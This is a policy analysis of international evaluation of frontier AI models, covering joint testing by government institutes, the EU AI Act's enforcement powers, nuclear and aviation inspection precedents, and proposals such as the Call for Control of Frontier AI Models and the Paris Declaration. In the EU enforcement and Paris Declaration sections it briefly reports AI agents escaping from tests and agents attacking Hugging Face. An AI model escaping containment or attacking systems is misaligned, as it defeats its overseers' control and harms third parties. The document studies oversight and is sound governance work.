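The clearest benefit of joint testing is that it exposes mistakes. An institute working alone could have published 89.9% as the pilot model's mathematics score and never learned that its setup was at fault. Teams from other countries can also test languages, laws and kinds of fraud that a British or American team would struggle to cover.

Participation also gives countries without frontier developers some expertise of their own. At the India summit in February 2026, Singapore's minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, compared AI with aviation. She said that Singapore makes no aircraft but cannot run a busy airport without caring how others build and maintain them (transcribed in Digital Watch, *AI Safety at the Global Level*, 2026).

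The main drawbacks of joint testing are the time it takes and the difficulty of keeping tests consistent. The pilot took weekly meetings among three teams for three fairly simple tests. For the agent exercise, members translated about 1,200 tasks and 1,000 tools, and each translation could introduce an error. As a compromise, members did not disclose which model got which score in the reports on the second and third exercises, so buyers cannot use those reports to choose a safer product. All the models that the Network has named were already public, so these exercises did not show whether several governments could test a frontier model together in the short time before its release.

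Dividing the work might avoid much of the delay. Many countries could write and check the tests in advance, in their own languages, and one or two institutes could then run them whenever a new model came out. The other members would have to trust those institutes, but they could check the logs afterwards, as the three teams did in 2024.

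## What legal powers would an international evaluator need?

The Network's joint tests needed no special legal powers, because the models it has named were already public. An international body that wanted to test a model before release, or to check whether a developer had published all its results, would need either the developer's consent or a legal right to insist. Such a right can come from a UN resolution, a treaty, or the law of a state or the European Union, which differ greatly in whom they bind.

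### A ladder of powers

The table lists five powers, starting with the one that is easiest to obtain.

| Power | What the body may do | Legal source | Who has it today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish | Report its findings without asking permission | A General Assembly resolution or other founding document | The Panel |
| Request information | Ask for documents, test results and incident records | Any founding document, if companies may refuse; a treaty with national laws, or EU law, if they must answer | The European Commission, with a duty to answer |
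| Enter and test | Examine models, records or buildings | The owner's consent, or a treaty with national laws behind it | IAEA inspectors, at nuclear sites |
| Compel | Obtain access over the owner's objection | National or EU law, which a treaty or the Security Council can oblige states to pass | The European Commission, for models on the EU market |
| Impose consequences | Fine a company, take its model off the market, or put sanctions on a state | National or EU law for companies; the Security Council for states | The European Commission and the Security Council |

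An evaluator can do useful work with only the power to publish. A company may also grant deep access voluntarily, as METR's work inside Anthropic shows. But the companies with the most to hide are the least likely to consent, and a company that does consent can end the arrangement after an unwelcome report.

### What the UN can require

The UN General Assembly can create bodies to help with its work and make recommendations to states on almost any subject under the UN Charter. Its resolutions are binding on internal UN matters such as the budget, so it could give a testing body engineers and computers. But it could not require the United States to admit those engineers or Anthropic to show them a model. Most international promises about AI are equally weak in law. Natorski describes them as soft law, meaning that states have made a political commitment without accepting a legal duty.

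The UN Security Council can bind states under Chapter VII of the Charter. It must first determine that a situation threatens or breaches international peace. It can then order measures such as sanctions, which every UN member must carry out, including members that opposed the decision. A decision needs the votes of nine of the Council's 15 members, and China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each block it by voting against it. China and the United States, which are home to most frontier AI developers, can therefore each block an inspection of their own companies.

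The UN Security Council addresses its orders to states, but it can require those states to regulate companies. Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, obliges every state to pass and enforce laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups. A resolution on AI could require every state to make its developers accept outside tests. However, the committee that oversees Resolution 1540 has no inspectors and mostly collects reports and arranges help. The Council would also have to agree that frontier AI threatens the peace, which seems unlikely while the US president rejects international control of AI altogether.

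A treaty avoids the veto, but it binds only the states that join, and they can usually leave. Each member then has to pass laws that bind its companies. The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that this can work for private industry, since its international inspectors regularly visit commercial chemical plants. Any member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member state, but no member did so in the treaty's first 25 years. Accusing another state is politically risky, and a search that finds nothing embarrasses the accuser. An AI treaty would probably work better if it relied on routine tests that nobody has to request.

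### How nuclear safeguards work

The IAEA's safeguards are the most complete system of international inspection. An inspector's right to enter a privately owned nuclear plant has three legal sources. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 obliges states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards. Each of these states then signs an agreement with the IAEA that covers all its nuclear material, and passes laws that require plant operators to cooperate.

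The treaty exempts the five states it recognises as nuclear powers from this duty. They accept inspections only at civilian sites they choose to offer. An AI treaty that similarly exempted the leading AI powers would leave out nearly all frontier models.

IAEA safeguards begin when a state declares its nuclear material and describes the design of its facilities. Operators record every delivery, transfer and loss. Inspectors check these records by counting items, weighing containers and taking samples for analysis. If the agency cannot resolve a discrepancy, it can ask for a special inspection. Its governing board can also report a state to the Security Council, since the agency has little power to punish anyone itself.

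Material accounting works like a bank balance. At each stocktake, inspectors calculate the material unaccounted for:

*opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock*

The answer is rarely exactly zero, because every measurement has an error and some material sticks to the inside of pipes. The agency therefore has to decide how large a gap matters. It uses a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb, which is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The agency aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity within about a month if the material could go into a weapon quickly, and within a year if it would need much more processing.

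Suppose a plant handles 800 kg of plutonium between two stocktakes, and the standard error of the balance is 1%, or 8 kg. If inspectors want no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm, they can raise the alarm only when the measured shortfall exceeds about 13 kg (1.645 standard errors). A thief who took 8 kg would then trigger it only about one time in four. To detect that theft nine times in ten, the inspectors would need a standard error of about 2.7 kg, or a third of a percent. This is one reason the agency also relies on cameras, seals and more frequent stocktakes at large plants.

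These goals are useful because they specify in advance what the inspectors are trying to detect, how quickly, and with what chance of success. No AI evaluator has yet published goals this specific for a whole country or company.

### What Iraq showed in 1991 and 2003

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and accepted safeguards. IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared sites and found the declared material in place. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave the IAEA and a special UN commission the right to inspect anywhere in the country. Their inspectors found a large secret programme to enrich uranium, some of it in buildings at Tuwaitha, which IAEA inspectors had been visiting for years.

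The accounting had mostly worked, but the agency had concentrated on the sites that Iraq declared. It could have requested special inspections elsewhere, but it had never done so to look for a hidden site, and it lacked the information to choose where.

The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, an extra agreement under which a state declares much more, including uranium mines, the manufacture of specialised equipment and some research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces to collect dust that might contain traces of enriched uranium. About 140 states now have the protocol in force, but a state can decline to sign it.

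Inspectors' correct findings about Iraq's nuclear programme did not prevent the 2003 invasion. In November 2002, the Security Council had ordered Iraq to give inspectors unrestricted access. On 7 March 2003, the IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Council that they had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme, and that documents about an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later. The American-led team that searched the country afterwards concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991.

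The earlier failure made the later finding easier to dismiss. Four days before the invasion, Vice President Dick Cheney said that ElBaradei was wrong and pointed to the agency's record of missing what Iraq was doing. An AI evaluator that certified a model as harmless before the model caused serious damage could expect its later findings to be dismissed in the same way for years. Even with every legal power in the table, it might be unable to make a powerful government accept them.

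### What could inspectors count in AI?

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviews 43 works that draw on the nuclear comparison and argues that it is useful, because finding out why a nuclear method would fail for AI is informative. Many researchers doubt that the comparison helps. Hatz lists the usual objections: AI has uses across the whole economy, it is digital and hard to detect, private companies do most of the research, experts disagree about the risks, and the technology changes quickly.

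Computer chips resemble nuclear material most closely. They are physical, expensive and come from few suppliers. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies. By comparison, the goods on one of the main nuclear export-control lists each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers. He suggests that states could declare three things:

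- advanced chips, each with its own identity number in a registry
- large data centres, with regular reports on how their owners use them
- training runs above a set amount of computation, before they begin.

Inspectors could then check chips at random. Suppose a country has registered a million chips and secretly moved 30,000 of them, or 3%. If inspectors ask to see 100 randomly chosen chips from the registry, they have a 95% chance (1 − 0.97^100) of finding at least one missing. This is much easier than measuring plutonium in pipes. Belfield also describes a remote method, in which auditors send a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips without learning what the chips are working on. A chip that does not answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run.

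One can estimate a "significant quantity" of chips. Several governments have used 10^26 training operations as the threshold for extra scrutiny of a model. An Nvidia H100, released in 2022, performs about 10^15 operations a second at best and perhaps 40% of that in practice. At that rate, 30,000 of them would need about three months to reach 10^26 operations, and 100,000 would need about a month. To catch such a run before it finished, inspectors would have to visit at intervals shorter than the run or monitor the data centre's power use remotely.

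But the threshold does not measure danger very well. The 8 kg figure for plutonium has lasted for decades because the physics of a bomb does not change, but the computation needed for a given AI ability falls as researchers find better methods. If it fell by a factor of three each year, a model that needed 10^26 operations in 2024 would need about 10^25 two years later, and its developer would not have to declare it. Belfield accepts that his proposals would be "much less motivating" if algorithms improved significantly or developers could spread training across many sites. Regulators could lower the threshold every year, but they would then have to watch many more companies.

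The finished model is harder still to account for. A theft of 8 kg of plutonium leaves the stock 8 kg short, but copying a model's weights leaves the original file unchanged. A digital fingerprint can identify a file, but it cannot show how many other copies exist. Material accounting therefore does not work for models, and inspectors would have to rely on access records, security checks and whistleblowers.

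Random checks can only select from declared chips, so they would miss any that never entered the registry, much as inspectors in Iraq missed what had not been declared. A very large data centre is hard to hide. Belfield estimates that a frontier training run in 2030 might need 5 gigawatts, as much as the largest nuclear power stations supply. But a smaller project that starts from a stolen or openly available model could fit in an ordinary building.

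Counting chips shows where someone could build a powerful model, but not what the model can do. An international evaluator would still have to run tests, and those tests change every few months. A treaty that named a particular benchmark would be out of date before enough states had ratified it. The Chemical Weapons Convention partly solves this problem by letting its members update the list of controlled chemicals without renegotiating the treaty. They added the Novichok nerve agents in 2019, the year after an attack with one in England. An AI treaty could establish the right to test and let a technical body choose the tests.

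### The EU's powers over general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act takes roughly that approach. Its main text gives the European Commission broad powers over the companies that provide general-purpose models, and a later regulation contains the technical detail.

The companies' own duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). An amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, did not postpone the power to fine model providers, but it did postpone the rules for high-risk systems. Those rules will apply from December 2027 to systems such as recruitment software, and from August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices.

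Before August, the Commission depended on developers to give it access to their models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reports that OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber in May 2026, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos had led to no access. The UK's AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos directly. Technical skill and a good relationship with a developer can therefore secure more access than a law that is not yet in force, though the developer decides who gets it.

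Four of the Act's articles matter most here. *Article 91* lets the Commission request from a company the documentation that the Act requires and any other information needed to check compliance, and the company must answer. The EU's scientific panel, which is separate from the UN's, can ask the Commission to send such a request.

Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the Commission's AI Office may evaluate a model if the information it has received is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, which broadly means a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. It must first consult a board of member states' representatives. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and can request access to the model, including its source code.

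Under *Article 93*, the Commission can then ask the company to comply with the rules, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also make the company's promises legally binding.

These articles mostly use the word "request", but *Article 101* backs the requests with fines. A company that ignores a request for information, refuses access or disregards a corrective measure can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, estimates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for a company like Alphabet. He also gives a lower cap of 1% for refusing information or access, but Article 101 contains no such cap.

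The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the technical detail. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can ask for a model's weights, for access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and for every level of access that the company's own employees have. It can also make the company switch off logs of what the evaluators do, so that the company does not learn the test questions. This addresses a weakness of embedded assessments, in which evaluators often work on the developer's devices.

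The Commission also chooses the experts. It must consider any contracts they have had with model providers over at least the previous 12 months, and any ownership, staff or resources they share with them. The company may object with reasons but cannot veto the choice. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it sees a risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a breach.

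On paper, the EU AI Office's powers go well beyond the access that Anthropic and OpenAI have granted voluntarily. The clearest gap is physical entry. The AI Office can inspect premises and interview people when it investigates certain AI systems, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, but Articles 91 to 93 give it no such right for models. Those systems include products that a company builds on its own model, so the AI Office might be able to inspect the company by investigating one of those products. Even then, EU officials cannot search an office in San Francisco without American consent. For a company based abroad, the main pressure comes from fines and the threat of losing European customers.

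### How the Commission has used its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq dates them 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported them on 26 August. One set of requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring models after release. Another, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and their training data.

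The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told the news agency dpa that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms (*Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic*, Rhein-Zeitung, 2026). *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the two American companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient. The Act thus let the Commission require an answer when the voluntary one was inadequate.

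On 6 November, the Commission sent both companies further questions about cases in which their agents had escaped from tests. The Act already obliged them to report serious incidents, and Virkkunen confirmed that they had done so. But she said that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. The system depends on what the inspected party declares, which is close to the weakness that Iraq exposed in 1991. But the companies' omissions may often be innocent, and a fine cannot make a company report an incident it has not noticed.

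By early December, the Commission was known to have used these powers only to request information. It had announced no evaluation of a model under Article 92 and no fine. In an open letter, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to go further. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises their argument that the strictest rules rest on companies' own declarations, and that the EU should be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. Four months is not long for a new regulator, and Virkkunen says requests always come before investigations. Still, nobody yet knows how much the AI Office would learn from full access to a model, or whether a developer would fight the request in court.

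The first legal dispute may be about unreleased models. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were part of a test. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a Commission official's view that the Act does not apply during testing, but does if a model gets out and affects the EU market. Some lawyers disagree. Under the Commission's reading, its powers over such a model would begin only after the model escaped, but an evaluator would be most useful before then. A treaty for an international evaluator would therefore need to cover internal models explicitly.

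Staffing also limits what an evaluator can do. The AI Office has more than 140 employees, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Christoph cites a report that recommends at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. Outside experts can fill some of the gap, but few people are qualified to evaluate a frontier model, and many of them have worked for the companies that develop these models.

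### Trade secrets, national security and dangerous results

A company that opens its models to inspectors risks losing its trade secrets. The EU's rules require outside experts to keep information confidential and to maintain security protocols. If the Commission issues preliminary findings of a breach, the company has a right to see the evidence against it, some of which may come from competitors. The Commission then shows the unredacted documents only to named outside lawyers and technical experts, who must not pass them on to the company. This lets the Commission use secret evidence in a fair proceeding, but does not settle how much the public should see. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, from 27 November, asks experts how long a company might delay publication, and whether a report should state that redactions affect its conclusions.

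An evaluator with a copy of a model's weights also becomes a target for thieves. Belfield noted in 2024 that no AI company's security was likely to stop criminal gangs or insiders, let alone a capable state. A new international body with staff from dozens of countries would struggle to do better. It would be safer for the evaluator to test on the developer's premises, on machines both sides have examined, and take away only the results. The evaluator would lose some independence, but nuclear inspectors also do most of their work at the operator's site and bring their own seals and instruments.

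National security is a harder problem, because governments may not want foreigners to have any access to a model. While the American export-control directive of June 2026 was in force, an inspector from Kenya or France could not legally have used Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even with Anthropic's permission. A treaty would have to require governments to exempt approved inspectors from such orders. It would probably also let a state reject individual inspectors, as IAEA agreements do, although a state could abuse that right to delay a test.

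The AI Act does not cover systems used only for defence or national security, and the Panel's mandate has a similar limit. If an army uses the same model that a company sells to the public, its government could argue that any close inspection would reveal military secrets. The Additional Protocol deals with this kind of objection through "managed access", which lets a state cover up sensitive equipment but still requires it to help the inspectors answer their question by other means.

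In the late 1990s, Russia, the United States and the IAEA worked on a stricter method for checking plutonium from dismantled weapons. Their equipment would have measured the material inside a closed container and shown only whether it passed agreed tests, such as exceeding a minimum mass of plutonium, without revealing the weapon's design. They built prototypes but never used the system routinely. An AI version might run secret test questions on a secret model in a sealed computer and release only the scores. Neither side would see the other's material, but the evaluators would also lose the transcripts. This would be a serious loss because transcripts can reveal a flawed test, as they did with OpenAI's protein-binding test.

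The results can be dangerous too. A report that a model can find a certain type of flaw in hospital software helps the hospitals, but attackers can also learn from it where to look. The evaluator could tell the developer and the affected organisations first, give governments a fuller account, and later publish the verdict with its uncertainty. The hardest step for an international body is sharing with governments, because its members include rivals. The IAEA circulates its reports on Iran to member states as restricted documents, and journalists have often obtained them within hours. An AI evaluator should assume that anything it sends to all its members will become public, and keep working details of attacks out of those reports.

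## What new international bodies have been proposed, and who supports them?

The EU can regulate only the models that reach its market, so researchers have designed bodies that would cover more of the world. An early paper, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020), proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Organization that would begin as a forum for policy debates and regulate more as more states supported it. Later designs differ mainly in what the body would evaluate, whom it would bind, and how it could start before all the major powers agree.

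### The main designs

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four possible bodies. Its co-authors included Bengio and employees of Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

A *Commission on Frontier AI* would review evidence, roughly as the Panel does now. An *Advanced AI Governance Organization* would set safety standards, help states apply them, and perhaps check whether they comply. A *Frontier AI Collaborative* would buy or develop advanced AI for countries that cannot build their own, much as the vaccine partnership Gavi negotiates on behalf of poorer countries. An *AI Safety Project*, similar to the European physics laboratory CERN, would give leading researchers computing power and models to study.

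The Governance Organization comes closest to being an international evaluator. The Safety Project would also test models, but for research. Ho and colleagues warn that it might struggle to get access to models and could draw safety researchers away from the leading companies.

Two other proposals describe the evaluator's job in more detail. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes an International AI Organisation that would certify countries rather than companies or models. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency more like the IAEA.

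| Design | What it would evaluate | Whom it would bind | How it could start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Existing research | Nobody | Governments appoint experts |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Whether states apply shared standards | States that join | A small group of leading AI states or allies sets the first standards |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | The risks of models it plans to share | Members that accept its conditions | Members pool money and sign contracts with developers |
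| AI Safety Project | Models that developers lend it | Nobody | Governments or companies provide computing power |
| International AI Organisation | National laws and regulators | States that want certification and, through them, their companies | Some states agree on standards and restrict trade with countries that fall short |
| International AI Agency | National rules, and later data centres | States that want advanced chips | Government testing institutes expand their joint work |

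### How aviation audits work

Trager and colleagues borrow much of their design from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states. ICAO sets minimum safety standards but does not inspect airlines. Each state certifies its own aircraft and licenses its own pilots, and the Chicago Convention of 1944 requires other members to accept those certificates and licenses if they meet ICAO's standards. A passenger who boards a Thai aircraft in Tokyo therefore relies on the Thai regulator, which Japan does not control.

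Since 1999, ICAO has audited the regulators themselves:

1. The state answers several hundred standard questions about its laws, staff, licensing, inspections and accident investigations.
2. Auditors visit and ask for proof, such as inspectors' training records or the file behind an airline's licence.
3. They mark each answer satisfactory or not. A state with 560 satisfactory answers out of 800 scores 70%.
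4. The state submits a plan to correct the failures, and ICAO follows its progress.
5. If the auditors find an immediate danger, they raise a "significant safety concern", which ICAO publishes if the state does not resolve it quickly.

The last step is necessary because the score weights every question equally, so a country could score 90% and still license airlines that nobody has checked.

An audit can have consequences even when no international body has the power to punish, as happened in Thailand. ICAO's auditors visited in January 2015 and found that the Thai regulator had not properly checked airlines before licensing them. Within months, Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai airlines. ICAO published its concern in June, and the United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating in December. Thailand set up a new regulator and re-examined its airlines, and ICAO withdrew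 the concern in October 2017. ICAO publishes findings, and governments decide how to respond. It does not certify countries, although Ho and colleagues describe states as banning flights from countries without ICAO certification.

In an AI version, auditors would similarly ask whether a country's regulator can demand access to an unreleased model, whether it has enough staff who could run a test, and what it did after the last serious incident. The auditors would not need to see model weights, which would avoid much of the trouble over trade secrets. The questions would also stay useful longer than a benchmark, since a regulator needs legal access and competent staff whatever the latest model can do.

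However, a good regulator can still approve a dangerous product. The United States had long scored well above the world average in ICAO's audits when its aviation regulator approved the Boeing 737 MAX. The regulator had left much of the checking to Boeing's employees. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An AI audit would face the same problem wherever a regulator relies on the developer's tests, so the auditors would at least have to repeat some of the regulator's evaluations.

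Enforcement would also be harder than in aviation. Trager and colleagues want certified states to refuse imports that depend on AI from uncertified countries, and to stop selling those countries specialised chips. Similar pressure worked on Thailand because its airlines needed Japanese airports more than Japan needed Thai airlines. But most of the states that might certify others' AI buy their best models from American companies, so if the United States failed the audit, a ban would immediately hurt their own businesses. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) discusses ICAO and its maritime counterpart as useful precedents, but concludes that AI governance cannot simply copy them.

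Such a body could also start small, as the Financial Action Task Force did. The G7, a group of rich democracies, started the task force, which sets rules against money laundering, in 1989 with 16 members and no treaty. About 200 countries and territories have since committed to its standards, partly because banks are more suspicious of customers from countries on its public lists. Ho and colleagues note that many states outside the organisation follow its rules because they think doing so is in their own interest. They suggest that a small group could deal with urgent AI risks first, although countries that had no part in writing the rules may be harder to recruit later.

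### An agency like the IAEA

Belfield proposes building his agency in five steps. Government institutes would run the first evaluations of frontier models, expand their network, and agree on safeguards at the AI summits. The agency would then monitor compliance with those safeguards and finally trial data centre inspections. Governments have completed much of the first two steps, though the network's members have not jointly tested a frontier model before release.

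Like the IAEA, the agency would also help its members benefit from the technology. Countries without approved rules could not import the most advanced chips. This restriction would give most states a strong reason to join, but it would require US cooperation, because US companies design most of those chips. Belfield expects the whole process to take years or decades.

Hatz found that most studies of an "IAEA for AI" stress its limitations. A common objection is that states do not agree about the danger of AI the way they did about the atomic bomb after Hiroshima. The nuclear history is less discouraging than this objection suggests, because even shared horror at the bomb did not produce quick agreement on how to control it. In 1946, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it, and one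 study in Hatz's review concludes that the Soviets saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. The IAEA opened only in 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968, when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading.

An AI agreement may likewise depend less on a shared theory of the risk than on whether the United States and China each see uncontrolled AI as a threat to themselves. States can also agree on a narrow rule while disagreeing about the rest. Xinhua reported that Amodei, speaking at the Security Council in September 2026, proposed starting with rules that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

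Another objection is that software is hard to inspect. Hatz cites a study by Baker, who replies that verification could become manageable if inspectors focused on chips and governments developed the methods early, though inspectors would still miss copies of a finished model. An international body that audits regulators avoids only part of the problem, because the regulators still have to inspect the software.

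Critics also point to the IAEA's difficulty with enforcement. In 1992, its samples showed that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. North Korea refused a special inspection, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, 14 years after inspectors caught the false declaration. An AI agency could not expect states to act on its findings merely because they were correct, and with AI the time between a warning and the harm could be much shorter.

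Given these problems, many researchers whom Hatz reviews would combine features of several institutions. For example, one body might assess the evidence, another audit regulators, and a third test models. This seems more realistic than waiting for a single agency, though someone would have to make sure that no important claim went unchecked.

### The September Call

Calls for a new body increased in the year before governments took up the idea. In 2025, a group of AI experts and public figures asked states to agree on "red lines" that AI must not cross, with an independent body to oversee them, according to Gizmodo's *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something*. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading technology firms, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked the US government to support an international effort on tools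 for controlling the pace of AI development, according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*.

The leaders of Finland and Norway launched the first broad political appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), on 21 September. It calls on companies to accept mandatory testing before release and give qualified independent evaluators enough access. It calls on governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to trusted evaluation. It also calls on UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds.

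The Call does not say whether an institution that "enables" verification would send its own inspectors or only supply methods for national inspectors to use. It also names no thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out, and does not say who would decide that a model has crossed one. Developers usually decide this now. If the institution relied on OpenAI's finding that a model had reached the company's High threshold, for example, OpenAI would in effect control when governments met.

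Twenty-two leaders signed at the launch, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed. A day later, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries plus the Commission in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, possibly counting Finland twice. Other leaders could still sign after the launch.

The signatories include Germany, Canada, Kenya, South Africa, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, so the Call has support beyond Europe. Five of the Network's ten members support it: Australia, Canada, the EU, Kenya and Singapore. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that effective safeguards need international cooperation because the risks cross borders, according to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*. But the United States, China, the United Kingdom and France, four of the Security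 Council's five permanent members, were absent from the launch.

### The Security Council meeting

France held the Council's rotating presidency that month and called a meeting on AI for 23 September. The Council had discussed AI before, but this was its first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). It was a briefing, so members gave speeches and did not negotiate a resolution.

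The invited speakers asked for more international mechanisms than most major powers were willing to offer. Bengio wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. Altman said "labs in San Francisco alone" should not make the most important decisions, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

The five permanent members answered in quite different ways:

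- *France* urged states to write rules together within the UN and set up a global mechanism for governing AI, according to Shang and Tan (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*.
- *The United Kingdom* wanted rigorous tests and a single set of global principles and standards, but did not propose a new institution. In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ed Miliband emphasised that Britain's institute works "hand in glove" with the United States and the leading developers.
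- *The United States* rejected a global regulator.
- *China* wanted the UN to be the main channel for global governance of AI, with a stronger voice for developing countries.
- *Russia* said that each state should decide on its own controls, and that international dialogue should take place between governments and by consensus.

France gave its support even though it had not signed the Call two days earlier. Britain may have been more cautious because its institute's early access to American models depends on good relations with the US government and the companies that develop them.

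### The Paris Declaration

On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris Declaration. The governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Only five of the Call's 20 countries signed. The Declaration praises the Call as part of the groundwork for cooperation but does not ask anyone to create the new institution.

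More surprisingly, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed although the US government did not. Smaller developers such as France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere also signed. No Chinese developer signed, nor did Google or Meta.

The Declaration is weakest on outside testing. In the text published by the Dutch government, developers promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company could refuse an evaluator because the risk seems too small, or because it has never granted that kind of access before. The Call, by contrast, would make testing before release mandatory.

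The Declaration is firmer elsewhere. All the signatories commit to comply strictly with rigorous safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, and to "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation". Developers also promise mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. This covers systems like the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which many rules for released products would not cover. The signatories see value in sharing information about incidents, but agree only to explore whether a new cooperation mechanism would help.

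The French safety group CeSIA said the Declaration lacks teeth, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). That is fair, since the Declaration has no penalties or deadlines, and nobody is responsible for checking whether the companies keep their promises. It may still be useful to evaluators, who can now ask a signatory to explain publicly why a particular test was not "appropriate".

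### What the United States and China want

The United States has consistently opposed global governance of AI. In February 2026, the White House technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that his government "totally" rejected it, according to The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*. He told the Security Council in September that "a prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. He argued that each country's elected representatives should regulate for their own people.

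Kratsios told the Council that his government works with developers to evaluate new models, and he supports international dialogue and the exchange of good practice. The United States could therefore accept shared test methods while rejecting an international inspector. An ICAO-style audit would leave national authorities in control of the tests, which might appeal to a government that wants national regulation. But the auditors would still judge whether American rules were good enough, and Kratsios presumably wants to avoid that kind of oversight.

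China speaks more warmly about the UN and has also founded its own body. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). China had proposed it a year earlier. The other founders include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan. Eight more countries joined soon after, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists Vietnam, Iran and Togo among five that signed on 31 July.

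WAICO thus has more member countries than the Call had at its launch, but its purpose is different. Its objectives include international cooperation and wider access to AI technologies and services, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). The agreement also aims to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", but Xinhua's summary mentions no power to test models. WAICO could take on testing later, since it was still settling its leadership and governance after the signing. As an evaluator based in Shanghai, it would then have to convince others that it could publish an unfavourable finding about a Chinese company.

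The two camps overlap. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said in July that WAICO could become a leading institution for global AI, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), and he signed the Call in September. It makes sense for a country without frontier developers to seek technology from one body and safety information from another.

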